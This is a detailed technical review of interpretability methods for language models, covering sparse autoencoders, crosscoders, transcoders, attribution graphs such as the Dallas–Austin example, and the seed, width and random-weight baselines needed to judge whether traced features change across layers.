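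Steering gave similar results. The researchers found which latents differ between positive and negative sentences, or between correct and incorrect answers, and added that difference to the codes at every layer. At equal shifts in the model's output probabilities, sparse-to-sparse learning did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly better than every alternative in 12. The margins for sentiment were modest. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with sparse-to-sparse learning changed the probability of a positive text by 0.213, compared with 0.193 for the output-trained SAEs.

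The gains in truthfulness are harder to interpret because the paper does not state their unit. The gain for Gemma 2 2B is 0.550. If this is a fraction, it means 55 percentage points, which seems implausibly large. If it is a percentage, it amounts to less than one of the 163 test questions.

All the steering figures are also measured against a model that already runs through the learned codes at every layer. In GPT-2 Large, inserting those codes raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 6.8% before any steering.

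The ablations show that the most active latents affect the output, and the steering shows that the codes contain usable directions, but neither experiment tests the links between latents. To test a link, one would remove a latent and check whether its supposed successor stops activating, as in the deactivation test on Gemma.

The evidence about particular chains is promising but limited. A latent in layer 14 of GPT-2 Large that fires on praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor in each layer up to layer 17. At each step, the strongest link accounted for between 27% and 31% of the total. In other chains, a latent for reported speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and a latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

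Kaneko and colleagues also had one language model describe 50 latents in layer 17 and their successors, and a second model judge whether the descriptions matched. The second model accepted 72% of the pairs, compared with 48% for output-trained SAEs and 2% for random pairs. The links therefore often connect latents with similar meanings, though the second model was given only the descriptions.

### How training can favour shared features

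All these designs favor sharing latents across layers in some way, so finding shared latents is weaker evidence than it may seem. The simplest reason they favor sharing is limited width. A crosscoder that represents a feature at four layers with one latent instead of four has three left for something else.

The sparsity penalty can add to this pressure. Take the latent that writes vectors of length 0.5, 4, 5 and 1.5. The penalty used by Lindsey and colleagues is 11λ whether one shared latent or four separate latents write these vectors. The Gemma Scope 2 penalty is instead based on the number of active latents, which is one for the shared latent and four for the separate ones. It therefore further favors merging latents across layers, even if the layers represent different things.

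For example, an early layer may represent the word "et" and a late layer the prediction that "al" comes next. If the two nearly always occur together, one latent can write both directions. The latent would then look like a single feature that persists across the layers but changes direction. This may be a fair summary if the model derives the prediction from the word, but the crosscoder would learn the same latent if both depended on something else. Removing the early direction and measuring the late one would help distinguish these cases.

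Sharing a dictionary can also distort the latents that are not shared. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers. Latents that belonged to only one model fired more often than shared ones and tended to mix unrelated concepts. If the same happens between layers, the latents that seem to appear or vanish at a particular layer would be the hardest to interpret, although they matter most for tracing how features change with depth.

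Sparse-to-sparse learning is likely to produce chains that make features look more persistent than they are. If the next layer's code does not contain a feature, the second phase of training does not encourage keeping a latent for it. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress latents that contribute little to this objective. These probably include latents for features that the model uses once and then discards.

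However, sharing parameters does not guarantee that latents will correspond across layers. Kaneko and colleagues also trained a version that used the same encoder for every layer, and it had the lowest scores of all the methods they compared for predicting one layer's latents from the previous layer's. They suggest that a single encoder had to compromise between layers with different requirements. The single-token result of Lawson and colleagues also went against their expectations and the design of their dictionary, which favors sharing between layers. It is therefore stronger evidence of change between layers than an equally large amount of sharing would have been of persistence, although the TopK rule could explain part of the result.

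## Attribution graphs of how features combine

An attribution graph estimates how much each active latent contributed to each later latent and to the output on a single prompt. It can therefore connect latents with different meanings, such as one for Dallas and a later one for Texas. Similar directions, joint firing and shared dictionaries can also link latents in different layers, but they don't show which latents produced which others on a given prompt.

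### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs from ordinary SAEs. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is its decoder direction, b is an offset and ε is the reconstruction error. The equation is exact because ε contains everything the latents miss. The researchers could therefore treat every latent and every error term as a node in the model's own computation.

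To score the nodes, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, here log P("are") − log P("is"). A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads the first prompt but the node takes its value from the second. Measuring this exactly requires a separate run for each node, so they estimated it from the gradient:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

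If a latent's activation is 2 on "teacher" and 5 on "teachers", and m rises by 0.1 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.3. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes. The estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers replaced the single gradient with gradients at ten points between the two values. They estimated the edges in a similar way and discarded nodes and edges with small effects.

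They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement in four types of sentence. Their measure of faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average, and m(∅) is the score with all nodes fixed that way. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole behaviour. On new sentences, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of it, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

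That comparison makes the latents look better than they are. Some of the nodes were error terms, each of which can carry a lot of unexplained information, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. The "neurons" were also not specifically the MLPs' hidden units, which Arora and colleagues later found could match SAE latents on this kind of task. The opposite test is more convincing. Removing only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms in place.

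Circuits small enough for a person to read account for less of the model's behavior. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like...", Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. In one of its two pathways, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect the boundaries of the clause help move this information to the end of the clause.

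The researchers also used a circuit to correct a classifier. They had trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to predict profession. Its circuit contained 67 latents, and they removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Their interpretations of the latents were therefore accurate enough to guide the correction, although the experiment did not test the circuit's edges.

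### Transcoders turn an edge into a product

MLPs make edges between SAE latents hard to interpret. SAEs can describe an MLP's input and output, but how the input affects the output depends on which hidden units are active, which varies with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one prompt. An ablation on that prompt cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

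Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

A transcoder's equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but x is the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output. Transcoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents in a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, where the researchers found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents.

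The residual stream carries what an early latent s writes forward to a later latent t. As in the deactivation test, the direct contribution of s to the score of t is

a_s × (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is its decoder direction and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The activation depends on the prompt, while the dot product depends only on the weights.

Normalisation and attention also complicate this. Before each MLP, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. Attention moves information between tokens with weights that depend on the text. Researchers therefore fix this divisor and the attention weights at their values on the prompt. Normalisation then divides by a constant, and each attention head multiplies by a constant matrix, so the contribution of s remains proportional to its activation.

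For example, let a_s = 4, d_s = (0.6, 0.8) and e_t = (0.5, 1). The dot product of d_s and e_t is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the contribution is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, or 2.2 if normalisation halves the stream. Suppose an attention head also passes the vector to a later token, with an attention weight of 0.5 and a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Ignoring the normalisation before attention, the later token receives 0.5 × 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). The dot product of this vector and e_t is 2, so after the same halving, s contributes 1 to the score of latent t at the later token.

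These direct edges leave out effects that pass through an intermediate transcoder latent. If s activates a latent u, which activates t, the graph shows this as a two-edge path. A latent's score is the sum of its incoming edges, plus any constant offset, so we can also use the graph to predict when the latent should switch off. If the edges into t add up to 3.7 and its threshold is 3, removing the edge of 2.2 leaves 1.5, and t no longer fires.

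### Cross-layer transcoders make shorter graphs

A feature that many MLPs reinforce in turn can produce a long chain of similar latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such chains with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a latent reads the stream at one layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

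ŷ(m) = Σ_{ℓ≤m} W_dec(ℓ→m) a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(m) is the predicted MLP output at layer m. An edge now sums everything the earlier latent writes to the residual stream before the later latent reads from it.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The graph made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them into latents at layer 1. For a prompt with a capitals analogy, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with CLTs.

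Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide how features change across layers. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other through successive layers. The CLT graph did not show this, which makes it misleading if the original model works that way. Per-layer transcoders may therefore be better for tracing how a feature develops, even when a CLT shows more clearly what influenced the answer.

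CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, because each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and that one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours. Gemma Scope 2 has per-layer transcoders for all five model sizes but CLTs only for the two smallest.

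### Error nodes and pruning

When a CLT replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, even with the largest CLT, which had 10 million latents. Those prompts excluded easy predictions, but the result still shows how errors build up when each layer receives the imperfect output of earlier layers.

For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error node. With attention and normalisation also fixed, this "local replacement model" reproduces the original output exactly. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the graph is right. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose letters were scrambled.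 Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the edges' absolute values and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

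Suppose a Texas node supplies 0.5 of the scaled input to the output "Austin", and a Dallas node supplies 0.4 of the input to Texas. The path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.2. If Dallas also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the output, its total influence is 0.3. Because this calculation ignores signs, two inputs that cancel each other both count as influential.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. They measure how much this pruning loses with a completeness score, which is the share of inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, counting discarded nodes as errors. The table shows the results for one prompt about an acronym.

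| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Graph size and reconstruction

McDougall and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with CLTs on Gemma 3, and tested skip connections in both. A skip connection adds a learned linear map from the MLP's input to its output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

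The matrix W_skip can reproduce the roughly linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can represent the rest. For both designs, skip connections reduced the fraction of variance unexplained at a given L0.

The researchers found that CLT graphs generally had fewer nodes and edges than graphs built with per-layer transcoders. They illustrated this with Gemma 3 1B and the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The CLT needed fewer latents than the per-layer transcoders to account for any given share of the total influence, and skip connections lowered the number for both. The published curves cover only this prompt.

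A joint replication by five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found less favourable results for skip connections. The replication, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, used the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. CLTs again did better than per-layer transcoders, even with equal numbers of parameters. On GPT-2, skip connections reduced reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score, and usually lowered it.

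A likely reason is that a skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error takes into account everything the connection passes on, while the replacement score counts only what came from latents. The Gemma comparison measured how few latents account for the influence, so a graph could score well on that measure and still depend heavily on error nodes. Matching the model's output more closely did not guarantee better graphs either. When the replication team trained GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions, the divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

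### The Dallas graph

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that computes, displays and tests attribution graphs on open models. Users can also generate the graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia. One featured example is Gemma 2 2B's response to "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is Austin, and one way to reach it is to first identify Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

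The public graph uses Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders, with 16K latents per layer. Hanna and colleagues grouped related latents by hand into "supernodes":

| Supernode | Token | Layers with a latent in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Capital cities, or "say a capital city" | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
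| Preposition followed by a place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

The intermediate step is the Texas group, which is active on the word "Dallas". In the graph, this step spans layers 4 to 20 rather than occurring at a single depth. The grouping does not establish whether its six latents represent one feature that several MLPs reinforce or different facts about Texas. Comparing the latents' directions and the text on which they fire would help answer this.

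To test the step, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found latents for California. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values, between layers 16 and 21. The most likely answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 0.44, to Sacramento, with a probability of 0.30. Austin's probability fell to 0.09. In a separate test, Neuronpedia suppressed the "capital" supernode, and the model answered "Texas".

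The two results suggest that the state and the request for its capital are separate parts of the computation. However, the changes in the Sacramento test were so strong that they might produce Sacramento even if the model did not normally use the Texas latents to reach Austin. Setting the Texas latents to zero without adding California would test more directly whether the model uses them. The paper describes the experiment as using CLTs, but the graph it links to uses per-layer transcoders, and the probability chart is labelled with a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

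### Why some combinations need an intermediate latent

Ameisen and colleagues traced how latents combine when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. In the first, a latent that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 contributes to latents for sums ending in 5. In the second, latents indicate that the sum is near 92, and the two pathways together favour 95.

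Latents for particular pairs of digits are necessary because a latent's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a latent read the two numbers directly, its scores would satisfy

score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

If the latent fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two scores on the left would exceed its threshold. At least one score on the right would then exceed it too, so the latent would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A latent that fires only when the sum is 5 therefore needs intermediate latents between it and the inputs. Counting how often latents fire together cannot explain why these are needed.

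Interventions supported the separation into pathways. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to what it would be if the model had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the latents for the final 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have made the last digit 2.

The digit-pair latents may partly be an artifact of the transcoder. In the joint replication, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show lookup rules instead. A transcoder can match an MLP's output on each problem while splitting a continuous structure into many separate latents.

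### What fixed attention hides

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Models typically complete it by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the output, but not that the repeated "Aunt" directed attention there.

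The omission can remove the most important step. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" back to the label "B" in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found "correct answer" latents by hand, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

An attention score can also be broken down into latents, but it depends on two tokens at once. If the first token's vector is Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, the second token's is Σⱼ bⱼgⱼ, and W is the matrix with which a head compares them, the score is

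Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

Each term is the amount by which one pair of latents raises or lowers attention. If each token has 100 active latents, there are 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds them to attribution graphs.

Individual heads can be hard to interpret too, because several may share one task. OpenMOSS, a research group that works on open interpretability tools, addresses this with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It replaces an attention layer with many simpler attention units, only a few of which are active on any token. These units can serve as nodes in the graph, just as transcoder latents do for MLPs. Neuronpedia hosts a version of the circuit tracer that combines Lorsa with tracing of what the units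 attend to. Lorsa fills a gap in graphs that use only transcoders, but it is a second trained substitute and adds its own reconstruction errors.

### From one prompt to many

A graph describes a single run of the model. The Dallas graph, for example, does not show how Gemma stores the capitals of other states. The dot product d_s · e_t is the same for every prompt, but a large value does not mean the model uses the connection. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so many pairs have large dot products by chance and never fire together.

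Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each dot product V by how the two latents fire over a large body of text:

V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

This made many more of the strongest connections interpretable, but it again relied on latents firing together. It also tends to miss inhibition, because a latent that suppresses another rarely fires alongside it.

Graphs for single prompts have a similar limitation, since they normally include only active latents. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed latents, although their inactivity helps to explain the answer. The researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

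Combining graphs is difficult because the same step can use different latents on different prompts. When the researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no latent was active on all twelve. Someone has to decide which latents belong together, which Hanna and colleagues describe as highly manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

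### Does the graph match the model?

A substitute can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation, so researchers have to check the graph's predictions against the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents in the original and measured how later latents changed. The ranking of latent pairs by influence in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with their ranking by measured effect. A latent's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

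They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. An edge between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a prediction about how a change at layer 2 will affect layer 17.

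The interventions in the case studies are a weaker check than they may appear. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so the interventions could not reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

Two 2026 papers applied the method to more models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the graphs to images in Gemma 3 4B. Both use per-layer transcoders and the same linear calculation of edges, so the checks on earlier graphs do not automatically apply to the new ones. In a 2026 study of whether models plan rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen took a stricter approach and stated what would count against that interpretation. They required evidence that the model represents the rhyming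 word before writing it, and that this representation affects which word it writes.

Graphs made from the model's own neurons would avoid the risk that a trained substitute computes differently from the model. But Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons, after their weak activations were removed, scored much worse than transcoders on reconstruction and interpretability at a given sparsity. Arora and colleagues used a better method of scoring importance, which could narrow that gap.

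## How much of a trace comes from the dictionary

When a latent in layer 10's dictionary has no counterpart in layer 11's, layer 11 may have erased the feature, or the feature may still be in the residual stream and layer 11's SAE may have learned different latents for it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much two dictionaries differ when the model has not changed the features.

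### Two seeds at one layer

The most direct control is to train two SAEs on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose did this for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. The researchers paired the latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131K latents, the figure was 30%.

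The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the latent assigned to it in another SAE responded to stray characters inside longer, often non-English words. If the two SAEs had come from neighbouring layers, a researcher might have concluded that the model stopped representing legal citations.

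The overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. A trace would therefore tend to show extra turnover at both ends of the network, even with identical settings at every layer. Several studies of Gemma 2 2B found the most change in its first layers, and seed noise could account for part of that.

Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred between seeds in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Balcells and colleagues used ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small, so seed noise probably does not explain all of the turnover they found. But a correlation of 0.95 is a different standard from a cosine similarity of 0.7, so it needs a separate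 baseline.

### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Sharing a random seed can also make layers look too similar. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the positive results of SAE Match probably depend on the shared seed. If latent 500 starts with the same decoder vector at two layers and training moves neither copy far, they will end up similar whatever the layers contain.

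Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far decoder vectors move early in training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder vectors still pointed close to their starting directions. After 10%, their cosine similarities to the starting vectors were concentrated near 0.8. If two vectors each have a similarity of 0.8 to the same starting vector but have moved in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That would pass the 0.5 cutoff that Laptev and colleagues used for flow graphs, even if the two latents represented unrelated things. The effect in Gemma Scope is probably smaller, because its SAEs were trained on at least 4 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the SAE in this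 experiment.

If two dictionaries with 16,384 latents each were matched at random, only about one latent would have a partner with the same index. Hundreds of such pairs would show that a shared starting point shaped both dictionaries. The matches could still be real, because training at each layer could move the same starting vector towards a feature present at both. The agreement between labels in SAE Match's later layers is also hard to attribute to initialisation alone, because the labels depend on the text that activates each latent.

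### The missing baseline

The tracing studies mostly report raw shares of latents that appear or vanish, without correcting for differences between seeds. Suppose two seeds at layer 10 match on 60% of latents, while layers 10 and 11 match on 45%. The raw share that vanishes is then 55%. But 40% have no match even within layer 10, where the model has changed nothing, so only the remaining 15 percentage points are evidence of change. Those 15 points are a quarter of the latents that a second seed reproduces. For the other 40%, the comparison does not show whether layer 11 kept or erased their features.

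The baseline has to cover both layers and use the same matching rule, threshold, width and L0 as the comparison between them. If two seeds at layer 11 matched on only 47% of latents, a 45% match between the layers would be weak evidence of any change.

If the SAEs at every layer share one seed, as in Gemma Scope, but the baseline compares SAEs with different seeds, the shared seed could make SAEs at neighbouring layers match better than two at the same layer. A fair test would compare the seed A SAE at layer 10 with the seed B SAE at layer 11, and then compare the seed A and seed B SAEs within each layer.

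The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 make part of this test possible. In the 4B model, for example, researchers can measure the change from layer 9 to layer 17 against a baseline at both ends. This would show how much changes over the whole span, but not which layer is responsible. Testing neighbouring layers is harder because the extra seeds cover only one combination of settings at four layers. If the neighbouring layer has no SAE with the same settings, a researcher would have to train one. This is feasible for a small model, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each SAE.

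### Dictionaries of different widths

Some interpretability researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's "canonical" units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with 768 to 98,304 latents.

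The first step was to look for latents that a wider dictionary has and a narrower one lacks. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.589 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.293 higher. The smaller SAE had therefore missed something in the activations.

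For the same reason, a feature can seem to appear between layers if the later dictionary has more working latents, as happens early in Bloom's suite.

Wide dictionaries also combine features into single latents. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE, and it approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

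Differences between dictionaries can make a trace look like a computation. Suppose layer 10's dictionary has latents for scientists and Germany, and layer 11's has one for Einstein. Layer 11 seems to have combined the two features, much like an AND gate, but a wider dictionary at layer 10 might also have an Einstein latent. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with 16K and 256K latents at every layer, so researchers can check. If the Einstein latent appears at layer 11 in both widths and at layer 10 in neither, there is stronger evidence that the change comes from the model rather than the dictionary.

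Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives the right list of features and recommend choosing the width that suits the task. In a trace, a count such as "3,000 new features at layer 11" is therefore meaningful only for a particular width.

### Splitting and absorption

Two dictionaries of the same width can divide a general feature differently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using a token's first letter, which is easy to verify. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and its direction includes a small component for the first letter.

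The researchers tested whether the model uses the first-letter component of latent 1085 by asking it for the first letter of "short". Removing latent 1085 damaged the answer far more than removing any other latent. When they took out the first-letter component beforehand, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The first-letter information was therefore in the residual stream even though the latent that seemed to represent it did not activate.

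The researchers also reproduced absorption in synthetic data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. Sparsity pressure alone can therefore produce the gap, even if the model does not change.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17, so absorption is unlikely to create a steady trend with depth, but it can distort any individual link. Their test does not work in later layers because attention has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

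Feature splitting is easier to detect. A layer 0 dictionary had one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues found such pairs by training a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and checking whether the second latent clearly improved the result. Running the same check at the next layer would show whether a feature that seems to split there was already divided between two latents.

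A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, can detect a feature without a dictionary. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, probes identified first letters better than the best latents of any SAE tested. If a probe for "starts with S" is equally accurate at layers 3 and 4, the information has persisted, even if the latents have changed. But a probe can only check part of a trace, not produce one, because it needs labelled examples of a feature the researcher already has in mind and can pick up information the model never uses.

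### The same information at a different scale

Dictionaries can also differ because activations are stretched more in some directions than in others. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared activations that contain the same information but are stretched differently. If one direction is stretched 100 times as much as another, an error of the same size before stretching adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error in that direction, so the SAE concentrates on it.

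In one synthetic test, undoing the stretching raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.506 to 0.913. In another, where the features already fitted the stretched activations, undoing it made recovery worse. Xiao and Wilson studied a model's output rather than pairs of layers, but neighbouring layers can also differ in how much their activations vary along each direction. Dividing all of a layer's activations by one number, as the Gemma suites do, does not remove that difference. The dictionaries for two layers could therefore differ even if the layers carried the same information.

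### Random transformers

Another control keeps the transformer's architecture but removes what it learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the results. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge which marked tokens had activated that latent.

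In the larger models, the scores for random and trained transformers were often similar. A control that gave each token a new random vector each time it occurred scored near chance. Readable latents may therefore reflect only patterns in the text that a random network preserves.

Depth did distinguish the trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

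H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, about 2.1. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random ones it was usually lower and did not show the same rise. The shift from detecting single words to detecting broader patterns is thus better evidence of learned change than the latents' readability is.

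A random transformer could supply a second baseline for tracing. Its layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, so a word's initial vector can persist through some of them. The "panic" chain in GPT-2 small might therefore have an equivalent in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues did not match latents between layers, so their results do not show how long such chains would be.

### Random directions

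Korznikov and colleagues instead put the randomness in the SAE. They began with synthetic data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of these were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare feature that seems to vanish at layer 11 may only be missing from that layer's dictionary.

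They then trained SAEs on real activations while holding one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and chance accuracy is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

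| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed close to its initial values also scored almost as well on automated labelling (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

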